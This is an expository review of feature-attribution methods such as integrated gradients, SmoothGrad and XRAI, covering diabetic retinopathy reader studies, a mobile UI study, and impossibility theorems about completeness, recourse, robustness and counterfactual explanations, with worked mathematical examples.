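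It is harder to tell whether the readers noticed the model's errors. According to Medical Xpress (2019), general ophthalmologists with assistance matched the model's accuracy but did not exceed it, while retina specialists began to do better. The general ophthalmologists could have matched the model by copying it, but the specialists had to overrule it correctly in some cases to exceed its accuracy, so they probably caught some of its errors. This comparison does not separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the model's grades.

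Sayres and Krause (2018), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, describe a case in which doctors improved on the model. A photograph showed moderate retinopathy, but the model gave another grade a higher score. Two of three unaided doctors saw no disease. All three doctors who saw the model's scores graded the photograph correctly, perhaps because the bar chart of scores showed some evidence for moderate disease. These doctors had no heatmap, so seeing the model's uncertainty may have been enough to make them look again.

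### Whether heatmaps find the disease

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods, including integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and XRAI, on two sets of chest X-rays with marked regions of disease. They scored each method by how well the pixels it highlighted matched the marked region, with 1 being a perfect match.

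For pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to outline the disease scored 0.404. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.596 for a network trained to locate it. The team also tested the methods by randomizing the classifiers' weights. Five of the eight failed on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images. Most methods also gave less consistent maps than the purpose-built networks when the team retrained a model or changed its design.

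These heatmaps are of little use to a doctor who wants to know where the disease is, even if they describe the classifier correctly. Arun and colleagues recommend instead using a network trained to detect or outline the disease.

Integrated gradients seems to do better on retinal photographs. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2025) counts how often heatmaps covered lesions that people had marked. In one dataset, the network correctly graded 238 of 415 images with grade 2 (moderate) retinopathy. The integrated gradients maps covered marked microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) in 224 of those 238 images, and GradCAM's maps did so in 190.

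However, the integrated gradients maps also covered the optic disc, a normal part of every eye, in 234 of the 238 images, more often than they covered any type of lesion. A map that spreads over most of the retina will cover nearly every lesion, so these counts are weak evidence that it picks out the disease.

The network graded the other 177 images wrongly. The integrated gradients maps covered microaneurysms in 144 of them and the optic disc in all 177. A doctor who accepted a grade whenever the map covered a lesion would have accepted most of the wrong grades too.

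Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, measured what share of the highlighted regions contained a lesion. They designed a network that scores small overlapping patches of a retinal photograph separately and averages the scores. Because averaging is linear, each patch's contribution is clear without choosing a path. On their own test images, 94% of the regions with the strongest evidence contained a lesion, compared with 66% for guided backpropagation applied to a standard network. Integrated gradients was also much less precise than the new network.

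### A reading study that includes the model's mistakes

Djoumessi and colleagues then tested their network's explanations with six ophthalmologists, who had to decide whether a photograph showed any retinopathy. The ophthalmologists worked either without help, with the network's prediction and confidence, or with the prediction, confidence and up to 12 boxes around the most suspicious regions. Each condition used 60 photographs, divided equally between healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease, and selected so that the network misclassified 15 of them.

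The study did not use integrated gradients, but it does test whether highlighting regions can help when the highlighting is fairly precise.

| Measure | Unaided | Prediction | Prediction and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Average time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

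As in the study by Sayres and colleagues, most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The highlighted regions seemed to help most with mild disease, but the difference from the prediction alone could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The regions clearly made readers faster, whereas the heatmaps in the earlier study had slowed readers down. Readers' confidence did not change significantly. Three of the six readers had co-written the study and marked lesions for it, so they may have been unusually good at using the highlighted regions.

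When the network was wrong, neither form of help significantly changed the readers' accuracy. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the network's errors did not harm the readers' decisions. But six readers and 15 photographs give only 90 decisions per condition, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Even on these photographs, readers decided faster with the highlighted regions than with the prediction alone (p = 0.003), so there is no sign that the regions made them pause to question the network.

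### A hospital screening programme

The University Hospital of Navarre in Spain has used integrated gradients in routine screening since July 2020. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes the hospital's tool, which advises four general practitioners on which patients to refer to an ophthalmologist. When the tool recommends a referral because of retinopathy, it calculates integrated gradients with Captum, using 20 steps. It then groups the resulting pixels into clusters and draws a circle around each cluster.

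The tool draws no circles on images that it classifies as healthy. The team adopted this rule because heatmaps had lengthened reading times in earlier research. The rule should also prevent some of the false alarms that heatmaps caused on healthy eyes in the Sayres study.

After the hospital introduced the tool, screening found more patients who needed attention, although general practitioners referred 13.3% fewer cases. The share of screenings that led to an in-person eye examination rose from 3.08% in 2018–2019 to 4.65% in 2022–2023. The tool also gives a recommendation and enhances the images, so this comparison does not show what the circles contributed. The quality of the photographs also varied considerably over those years.

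One doctor accepted 87% of the tool's referral proposals and another accepted 23%. An ophthalmologist reviewed 328 cases in which a general practitioner had graded the disease as mild and rejected the tool's proposal. The ophthalmologist agreed with the tool in 306 of them. The doctors had rejected these correct proposals even where the tool drew circles. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the doctors trusted the tool to different degrees and lacked a standard screening protocol.

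### App designers and XRAI

Schoop, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis*, tried XRAI with phone app designers. Their network predicts from a screenshot whether people will think they can tap a selected element, such as a button or a line of text. The team modified XRAI to rank the known rectangles of screen elements instead of segments based on colour. A second explanation showed similar screens from other apps, some with elements that the network classified as tappable and some without.

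The team showed the system to 14 professional designers and analysed the written feedback of the 13 who provided any. Eleven considered the system accurate, and seven thought it could save time compared with user studies. At least five praised the similar screens, but only two called the heatmap useful, and four found it confusing or wanted better instructions. One designer wrote that the heatmap "definitely needs some mental shift to understand", and another wrote that it did not match how they judged a design.

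The heatmap shows which parts of the screen influenced the prediction for the one element the designer selected. A caption can be bright because it makes the button beside it look tappable, even if nobody would try to tap the caption. Schoop and colleagues warn against the easy mistake of reading the heatmap as a map of what people can tap, but do not report how many designers made it. They also warn that a designer cannot compare XRAI's values between screens.

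Some of the designers wanted more than an explanation of the prediction. One asked for recommendations such as increasing the colour contrast, which is a request for recourse. The study collected opinions and did not measure whether the heatmaps led to better designs.

Schoop and colleagues suggest that if a designer removed strongly highlighted text near a button, the network would probably stop classifying the button as tappable. An attribution does not guarantee this, because another cue, such as an icon, may keep the prediction unchanged.

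## Proofs that desirable properties conflict

Between 2019 and 2022, three groups proved that some properties people often want from an attribution contradict each other, so no method can have them all. A poor result in a test or a reading study, by contrast, may only mean that someone needs to design a better method.

### Completeness and weak dependence

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear model, $w \cdot x + b$, in each, with its own weights $w$ and constant $b$. People usually explain a linear model by its weights, which are the same for every input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, ask for something similar within each region. They call an attribution weakly dependent on the input if it depends only on the region's weights and constant, so that every input in the region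 gets the same attribution.

Plain gradients have this property, but integrated gradients does not. Srinivas and Fleuret show this with the two-piece function that Yang and colleagues later used to argue against distant baselines. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients ranks $x_2$ first at (1.5, 1.5) and $x_1$ first at (4, 4), although both inputs lie in the same region.

If completeness means that attributions add up to the change in score, it conflicts with weak dependence. Weak dependence fixes the attributions within a region, but the score usually varies between inputs in that region.

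Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result with a looser definition of completeness. They only require that some formula can recover the change in score from the input, the baseline and the attributions at each. Plain gradients meet this requirement in a ReLU network without constants, because the score there equals the sum of each feature's gradient times its value. The constants, which engineers call biases, cause the trouble. Two functions with one feature show why:

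$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad g(x) = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - x)$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both equal $x$ at first, but $f$ levels off at 1 and $g$ at 2. At the baseline $x = 0$ both gradients are 1, and at the input $x = 3$ both are 0. The flat pieces differ only in their constants, which don't affect the gradient. Between the baseline and the input, the score rises by 1 in $f$ and by 2 in $g$, so no formula that uses only these two points and the gradients there can give the correct rise for both functions.

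The general proof is a counting argument. With $D$ features, a region's linear model has $D$ weights and one constant, but an attribution has only $D$ numbers, so some different linear models must share an attribution. These models give different scores somewhere in the region, so no formula can recover both models' scores from the attribution they share. The argument does not apply to networks without biases, or when the input and the baseline lie in the same region, where the constant cancels out.

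The counting step also needs an unstated assumption, because two numbers can be packed into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. Nobody would want an attribution that worked like this, but the proof has to rule it out. The result holds if attributions must change continuously with the weights and constants, which excludes such codes.

Srinivas and Fleuret's way out is to give the biases attributions of their own. For a ReLU network with biases $b_j$, their full-gradient representation splits the score exactly:

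$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

The gradients and bias terms are constant within each region, and full-gradients need no baseline. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the first constant gets 1, while the constant inside the ReLU and $x$ both get 0. These attributions sum exactly to the output, but they give no credit to $x$, the feature that integrated gradients was designed to credit. They also depend on how the network is built. The formula $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ computes the same function with one bias instead of two, so full-gradients break implementation invariance.

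For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret merge the terms into a single saliency map called FullGrad. This map has one number per pixel again, so the theorem applies to it. In a remove-and-retrain test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, removing the pixels that FullGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy more than removing those ranked highest by any competing method. The best way to merge the terms depended on the test. Keeping their signs helped in a task that turns a handwritten 8 into a 3, but hurt in the remove-and-retrain test.

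### Recourse and robustness

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider users who want to change a model's decision. Suppose a user with input $x$ can move a distance of at most $\delta$. An attribution $\varphi(x)$ is recourse sensitive if it points towards some input $y$ within reach that would satisfy the user:

$$\varphi(x) = c\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } c > 0$$

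This requirement is lenient because any direction that works is acceptable, the size of the attribution doesn't matter, and the attribution can be anything if no change within reach would help. The second property is robustness, which here means that the attribution changes continuously with the input, so very similar users get very similar advice.

The running example is a website that checks the contrast of profile pictures. In a simplified version, $x$ is the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person. The site accepts a picture if $x$ is at most −1 or at least 1, so it can score pictures by $x^2 - 1$ and accept those that score zero or above. Suppose users can make the background up to 1.5 units lighter or darker.

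At $x = -0.7$, only a darker background works, because lightening it by 1.5 gives 0.8, which the site still rejects. At $x = 0.7$, only a lighter background works, and between −0.5 and 0.5 either works. A recourse-sensitive attribution must therefore be negative at −0.7 and positive at 0.7. If it is also continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in between. Zero gives the user no direction, even though every user in that range can get accepted, so no attribution can be both recourse-sensitive and continuous.

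The table shows what three methods give for this score. The last is a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change that would get the picture accepted.

| Method | $x = -0.7$ | $x = 0$ | $x = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad | −1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Smallest change | −0.3 | −1 or 1 | 0.3 |

At −0.7, integrated gradients gives an attribution of 0.49. This is a correct share of the score, which rises by 0.49 between 0 and −0.7, but a user who took its positive sign as a direction would move the wrong way. SmoothGrad gives the right direction everywhere except at 0, where it gives none. The counterfactual explanation always provides recourse, but it jumps from −1 to 1 in the middle.

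Integrated gradients gives continuous attributions for a continuous model with one feature. With several features and ReLUs, its attributions can jump, as they do for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, although Fokkema and colleagues describe the method as always continuous. It can therefore lack both recourse sensitivity and continuity.

They prove that, for any reach and almost any goal that depends on the model's output, some continuous model creates this conflict, but not that every model does. In the picture example, the conflict disappears if users can only change the background by less than 1, because those in the middle then have no recourse and the attribution can pass through zero there. It also disappears if they can change it by 2 or more, because everyone can then choose a lighter background.

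For models with one feature, Fokkema and colleagues work out exactly when both properties are possible. The condition is that everyone who has recourse, apart from users who are already satisfied, can be assigned a direction that works, left or right, without the "left" and "right" groups touching. They extend this condition to models with many features when each user can change only one feature.

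Another exception is a classifier whose accepting region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the region. Every rejected input then has exactly one nearest accepted input, which moves continuously as the rejected input moves, so the smallest change has both properties. Linear classifiers have convex accepting regions. The contrast check accepts −1 and 1 but rejects 0, so its accepting region is not convex. Adding one squared feature to a linear model can bring the conflict back.

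More generally, under mild conditions, the smallest change jumps only at inputs with more than one nearest accepted input. For a simple accept-or-reject decision, these inputs together have zero volume, but many users may be close to one. For example, the contrast check gives opposite advice to users at −0.01 and 0.01. Both pieces of advice work, which makes the jump less troubling, and Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse ahead of robustness when the two conflict.

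They also suggest changing what an explanation contains. It could use a more abstract feature, such as contrast itself, so that all users with rejected pictures are advised to increase it. Or it could list several options, telling everyone with a rejected picture that either −1 or 1 would be accepted, although some could reach only one of them. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) calls such lists robust if the lists for two close inputs differ only in proportion to the distance between the inputs. It warns that even this may be impossible.

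Retraining a model creates a similar problem. If two features always have the same value in the data, one network may rely on the first and an equally accurate network on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network must then differ between them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable across such models and complete at once. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features.

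### No explanation is best in every neighbourhood

An attribution has one number per feature, like the weights of a linear model. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods fit a linear model to the network. Each method uses a different set of altered inputs, called a neighbourhood, and finds the linear model that best matches the network there.

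SmoothGrad's neighbourhood consists of noisy copies of the input, and the plain gradient is the limit as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros uses copies scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1. These three methods match the network's gradients. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients average the gradients because the average is the single number that minimizes squared error to a set of numbers. SHAP and another widely used method, LIME, match the network's outputs on copies with some features set to zero.

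A linear model that fits one neighbourhood can fail in another. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. The corresponding flat line at 1 is exact from 1 to 2 but wrong by 1 at $x = 0$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns $x$ a credit of 1 over a distance of 2, which is a slope of 0.5. The line $0.5x$ is exact at 0 and 2 but wrong by 0.5 at $x = 1$. No line fits $f$ exactly over the whole range from 0 to 2. The line with the smallest maximum error, $0.25 + 0.5x$, is wrong by 0.25 at 0, 1 and 2.

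Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem generalises this. Let $d$ be the largest error of the best compromise. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. If its error were below $d$ everywhere, it would beat the best compromise, which is impossible. Its error must therefore be at least $d$ at some input, so its largest error is at least $d$ in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

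When $d$ is zero, as it is for a linear network, the theorem imposes no constraint, and one explanation can be right everywhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that common explanations give users no new information about a model that could be arbitrarily complex, but become informative if users can assume that the model is simple or robust.

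The theorem also doesn't establish where an explanation fails, so the bad neighbourhood could be far from any input the user cares about. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the 2024 PNAS paper, closes this gap for complete and linear methods.

Han and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. They changed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should leave the prediction almost unchanged if the method is good. When they set these features to zero, integrated gradients, gradient times input, SHAP and LIME did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. Picard and colleagues later proved that a similar pattern holds for linear models.

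To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose that an explanation of a linear model should return the model's weights. SmoothGrad and plain gradients do this. Integrated gradients returns each weight times the feature's value, so they recommend leaving out that multiplication for continuous data. The modified method suits a user who wants to know how fast the score changes, but it is no longer complete, so it doesn't suit a customer who wants the parts of an insurance premium to add up.

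### Conflicts among counterfactual explanations

A developer might use counterfactual explanations instead of attributions because they always provide recourse when it is achievable. But desirable properties of counterfactual explanations also conflict. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) consider classifiers whose features take a limited number of values. They state nine axioms for methods that produce counterfactual explanations and prove that no method can satisfy any of seven combinations of these axioms.

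One of these conflicts appears in a cruder contrast check, where the person and the background are each either light or dark and the site accepts a picture only if they differ. Suppose a method must satisfy four axioms:

- Every user gets an explanation.
- No explanation is empty.
- Users with the same decision get the same explanations.
- An explanation lists only values that the user's picture does not already have.

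The site rejects light-on-light and dark-on-dark pictures. An explanation for a light-on-light picture can list only dark values, and an explanation for a dark-on-dark picture can list only light ones, so the two users cannot get the same explanation. The third axiom is much stricter than robustness because it applies to all users with the same decision, however different their pictures are.

Another conflict is that no method can always provide an explanation that lists only values different from the person's own and also guarantees a different decision for everyone who has those values. Suppose a bank lends only to people who have a steady job and ask for a medium-sized loan. It refuses an applicant who asks for a medium loan but has no steady job. Getting a steady job would work for this applicant, but it doesn't guarantee approval in general, because the bank also refuses people with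 steady jobs who ask for large loans. An explanation that guarantees approval has to include the medium loan, which the applicant has already asked for.

Amgoud and Cooper find five types of counterfactual explanation, and each type has a weakness.

| Type | What it lists | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values shared by every input with this decision | May not exist |
| Local necessary reason | Values of this input that, if all replaced, always change its decision | May not exist |
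| Global sufficient reason | Values that rule out this decision for any input | May include values the input already has |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | New values that rule out this decision for any input | May not exist |
| Credulous sufficient reason | New values that change the decision for this input | May not work for other inputs |

Nearly all existing methods produce the last type, which is enough for an applicant who wants recourse in one case. A bank that wants to send the same letter to everyone it refuses needs a global reason. It could write that a steady job and a medium loan guarantee approval, but some applicants would already meet one of these two conditions.

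## The 2024 impossibility theorems

Completeness and linearity are compatible, unlike the sets of properties in the previous section, and integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both. Bilodeau and colleagues study what a user can learn from an attribution with these two properties. They show that, unless the user knows something more about the model, such an attribution can be no better than random guessing for predicting how the model would respond to a small change in a feature.

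Bilodeau and colleagues posted the paper in December 2022, and PNAS published it on January 9, 2024. The requirements in the paper are compatible, and the problem is what people infer from the attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which fits the recourse and robustness theorem better.

### Two models with the same attribution

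Suppose a lender scores applicants by how much credit they already have. The applicant's amount is 1, the baseline of 0 stands for no credit, and the lender uses one of two models:

$$A(x) = x, \qquad B(x) = \begin{cases} 1.5x & \text{for } 0 \le x \le 0.8 \\ 2 - x & \text{for } 0.8 < x \le 1.2 \end{cases}$$

Under model A, more credit always raises the score. Under model B, more credit raises the score until credit reaches 0.8, perhaps because it suggests experience with loans. Beyond 0.8, more credit lowers the score.

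Both models give a score of 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. There is only one feature, so by completeness its attribution is the whole increase, 1, in both cases. For B, integrated gradients computes this by averaging the gradient along the line: 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.

If the applicant's credit rises to 1.1, the score rises to 1.1 under A and falls to 0.9 under B. The applicant should therefore borrow more under A and repay under B, but the attribution is the same for both. Knowing the scores at the input and the baseline would not help, because those are also the same for both models.

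The attribution is correct for both models, since a credit of 1 instead of 0 raised the score by 1. But it doesn't tell the applicant how a further small change in credit would affect the score, which is what the applicant wants to know.

### How to score a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's problem as a hypothesis test about one feature $j$ of one input $x$. The test concerns what the model would output if feature $j$ took some other value between $x_j - \delta$ and $x_j + \delta$, a range called the neighbourhood here. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.2.

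The user has two hypotheses about the neighbourhood, such as "the score rises with the feature" and "the score falls". The user sees the attributions for all the features, but not the model, and has to choose. The choice can involve chance, so let $h(a)$ be the probability that the user answers "rises" after seeing the list of attributions $a$. If $\Phi(f)$ is the list that the method gives for model $f$, the two rates that measure success are

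$$\text{true positive rate} = \inf_{f\ \text{rising}} h(\Phi(f)), \qquad \text{true negative rate} = \inf_{f\ \text{falling}} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr]$$

The symbol inf means the lowest value over all the models of interest. A true positive rate of 0.9 therefore means that the user will recognise each rising model at least 90% of the time.

A perfect test has a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 1. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" with probability $p$ has a true positive rate of $p$ and a true negative rate of $1 - p$. These sum to 1 for every $p$, so by this standard an attribution helps only if it raises the sum above 1.

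The worst case is a demanding standard, because a single unfavorable model can reduce a rate to zero. It suits users who need a guarantee and don't know which model is being explained. The theorem does not cover the average rate, which is what users need if they are content to be right most of the time.

### The two assumptions

The theorem requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood, meaning one that differs from the input by more than $\delta$ in feature $j$. If the baselines come from a distribution, such as the training data, some of them must differ by that much.

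Without this assumption, an attribution can show whether a model rises or falls. Suppose the neighbourhood runs from 0 to 2, the baseline is still 0, and every model of interest either rises or falls throughout that range. A positive attribution then proves that the model rises. But a baseline inside the neighbourhood doesn't always help. Integrated gradients always assigns zero to a black pixel when the baseline is black, so that pixel's attribution can't distinguish any two models.

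The other assumption is that the models of interest include piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks easily meet this. Between 0 and 1.2, model B is just

$$B(x) = 1.5x - 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8)$$

which is a linear function and one ReLU.

The theorem uses completeness and linearity only for models that are sums of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Linearity then means that feature $j$ gets the attribution it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Completeness determines what that is:

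$$\Phi_j(f) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

Here $X_j$ is the baseline value of the feature, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over baselines if there are several. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, derive the same formula for a single baseline slightly differently. They consider a model that takes many features as input but uses only one, and add sensitivity (b) so that the unused features get zero attribution.

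This formula does not depend on the choice of path, and the Shapley value agrees with integrated gradients when both use the same baselines. The theorem also covers Guided IG, which violates linearity in general but gives exactly these attributions for such sums.

### Fixing the behaviour and choosing the attribution

In model B, the steeper slope of 1.5 far from the input offsets the fall near it. The general proof uses the same kind of offset to combine any behaviour near the input with any attribution.

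Start with a function $g$ that behaves in any way one likes near the input. Then add a multiple of a function that is zero throughout the neighbourhood and grows outside it:

$$r(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - \delta - z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - x_j - \delta), \qquad f_t(z) = g(z) + t\,r(z)$$

Inside the neighbourhood $f_t$ is identical to $g$, whatever the value of $t$. The attribution, however, is

$$\Phi_j(f_t) = g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[g(X_j)\bigr] - t\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(X_j)\bigr]$$

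The average of $r$ over the baselines is positive because some baselines lie outside the neighbourhood. We can therefore give the feature any attribution by choosing $t$.

For example, take $g(x) = x$ (model A), with a baseline of 0 and a neighbourhood from 0.8 to 1.2. At the baseline $r$ equals 0.8, so the attribution is $1 - 0.8t$. Setting $t = 7.5$ makes it −5. The new model equals 6 at the baseline, drops to 0.8 at $x = 0.8$, and then rises through the input as model A does. An applicant who read the −5 as advice to reduce the feature would lower the score.

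The trick doesn't depend on extreme slopes, so it also works for models that can't change quickly. For example, a model could fall with slope 0.25 between the baseline and 0.8, then rise with slope 1 inside the neighbourhood. It loses 0.2 and regains it, so the attribution is 0. The mirror image of this model falls inside the neighbourhood, and its attribution is also 0. The gentle slope cancels the steeper one because the part of the line outside the neighbourhood is four times as long as the part inside.

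### The bound

The main theorem says that for any complete and linear method, and any way of using its attributions,

$$\text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate} \le 1$$

The proof uses the construction to choose a rising model and a falling model that have the same attribution for feature $j$. The functions for the other features are identical in the two models, so the models have the same list of attributions $a$. The user sees only $a$, and therefore answers "rises" with probability $h(a)$ in both cases. The true positive rate is a minimum over all rising models, so it is at most $h(a)$. The true negative rate is likewise at most $1 - h(a)$, so the two rates sum to at most 1.

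The obvious rule, to answer "rises" when the attribution is positive and "falls" when it is negative, does worse than the best the bound allows. Some rising models have an attribution of −5, so the rule's worst-case true positive rate is 0. Model B falls and has an attribution of 1, so the worst-case true negative rate is also 0. A coin flip does better in the worst case because no model can make it reliably wrong.

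The argument needs only one such pair of models, but the construction supplies a pair for every possible attribution, so a user can't dismiss the problem as a rare exception. An attribution of 100 is as ambiguous as one of 0.1, and there is no threshold above which the user is safe. Bilodeau and colleagues express this in terms of the test, saying that for every model on which it gives the right answer, there is an equally simple model on which it gives the wrong one.

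The theorem assumes that the user has the attributions for only one input. An applicant who also had the attributions for a credit value of 1.1 could tell the models apart, because the attribution would be 1.1 under A and 0.9 under B. But by completeness, comparing the two sets of attributions amounts to comparing the model's scores at credit values of 1 and 1.1.

### Recourse and spurious features

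The first corollary is about recourse, and the lender's two models already illustrate it. In the worst case, a user cannot tell from integrated gradients or SHAP whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. Fokkema and colleagues had shown that recourse conflicts with attributions that vary continuously. This corollary holds even when the attributions can be discontinuous.

The second corollary is about spurious features. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a watermark on an X-ray, and the hypotheses are that the model's output is constant in the feature near this input, or that it varies by some noticeable amount. Two more models with one feature, again with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, show how both kinds of mistake arise:

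$$C(x) = \begin{cases} 1.25x & \text{for } x \le 0.8 \\ 1 & \text{for } x > 0.8 \end{cases} \qquad D(x) = \begin{cases} -1.25x & \text{for } x \le 0.8 \\ 5(x - 1) & \text{for } x > 0.8 \end{cases}$$

| Model | Attribution | Change in output if the feature rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.1 |
| B | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | +0.5 |

Model C is the saturated function again, and the feature gets full credit even though it has no effect near the input. Model D is more worrying for an auditor. Its output reacts to the feature more strongly than any other model's, but the attribution is zero because the output happens to be the same at the input and the baseline.

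Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this result with the 2017 paper's claim that integrated gradients "can be used for accounting the contributions of each feature". The claim is true if "contributions" means each feature's share of the rise in output from the baseline, as completeness proves, but it is false for models C and D if the word means each feature's current influence on the output.

The one safe inference here is that if a feature's attribution is nonzero and accurately calculated, the model uses that feature somewhere. This follows because sensitivity (b) gives zero to a feature that the model ignores everywhere. Model C, for example, uses its feature below 0.8. Model D rules out the reverse inference, from a zero attribution to an unused feature, which is the one people would like to make about watermarks.

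### Why the plain gradient passes a local test

The plain gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so it separates them. It also separates C from D, with values of 0 and 5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can pass this kind of test when the neighbourhood is small enough, while integrated gradients and SHAP still fail it.

The gradient depends only on how the model behaves very close to the input, so changes near the baseline can't affect it. It describes the model's behaviour better in a smaller neighbourhood, because most functions are nearly linear at a small enough scale. Shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't help integrated gradients. Model A rises and model B falls within 0.01 of the input, just as they do within 0.2, and integrated gradients still gives an attribution of 1 for both.

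How small is small enough depends on the model. Suppose the gradient of a one-feature model changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit the feature moves. If the feature moves by less than

$$\frac{|f'(x)|}{\beta}$$

the slope cannot reach zero, so the sign of the gradient at the input holds all the way. The ripple used earlier to explain SmoothGrad, $0.01\sin(1000x)$, has a gradient of 10 at $x = 0$, and its gradient can change at a rate of 10,000. The sign is therefore guaranteed for moves of up to 0.001. After about 0.0016 it really does reverse. A loan applicant can't do much with advice that is good for a thousandth of a unit.

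So the gradient passes if the neighbourhood is chosen to suit the model, but no single distance works for all models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* makes the same point with a different definition of success. There, an explanation is informative if it further narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of other inputs, once the prediction for the explained input is known.

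By that definition, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Changing such a function in a tiny region around the input can give it any gradient there without altering any of its predictions on the sample. Gradients remain uninformative if there is a limit on how steep the model can be, but not if there is a limit on how quickly its gradient can change, because altering the gradient at the input then has to affect a region of some size.

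The local test also favors the gradient because it tests exactly what a gradient measures. The attributions of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give the four models' changes in score from the baseline, but the gradients of 1, −1, 0 and 5 do not.

### Models drawn at random

Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result, since bad pairs of models could exist but be rare. Over a simple class of polynomials, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time.

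A case that one can work out by hand gives a figure in this range. Let the model be $f(x) = ax + bx^2$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently and evenly from −1 to 1. The input is 1, and the baseline is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The average output over the baselines is $b$, so

$$\Phi(f) = (a + b) - b = a, \qquad f'(1) = a + 2b$$

The attribution does not depend on the coefficient $b$, although $b$ has twice the effect of $a$ on the slope. For example, with $a = 0.2$ and $b = -0.5$, the attribution is 0.2 and the slope is −0.8. When $a$ is positive, the attribution has the wrong sign whenever $b$ is below $-a/2$. Negative values of $a$ are symmetric, so averaged over all $a$, the sign is wrong 37.5% of the time.

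An error rate of 37.5% is better than the 50% expected from random guessing, so the average case is less severe than the worst case. A method that is wrong this often would still be a poor basis for advice, especially since these models are among the simplest curved functions.

The proof of the 25% to 50% range requires the baseline values to average zero, a condition missing from the proposition. With other baselines, the range can fail. If the baseline in the example is always 2, the attribution is $-a - 3b$, and its sign is wrong about 96% of the time. This is mostly because the baseline now lies above the input, so a rising model has a lower score at the input than at the baseline. A user who knew this could flip the sign and be right about 96% of the time.

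All such percentages depend on how the models are sampled. Training does not pick a network's coefficients at random, so the proposition mainly shows that the failures extend beyond a few contrived functions. How often trained networks behave this way has to be measured.

### Linear models and near-linear ones

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because changing a linear model's behavior far from the input also changes it nearby. With a single baseline, a feature's weight is its attribution divided by the difference between its input and baseline values, provided that difference isn't zero. The weight is enough to answer both the recourse question and the spurious feature question, for steps of any size.

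Models that are almost linear are almost exempt. For a smooth model with one feature, a baseline at distance $d$ from the input, and a gradient that changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, the attribution satisfies

$$\bigl|\,\Phi(f) - f'(x)\,(x - x')\,\bigr| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta d^2$$

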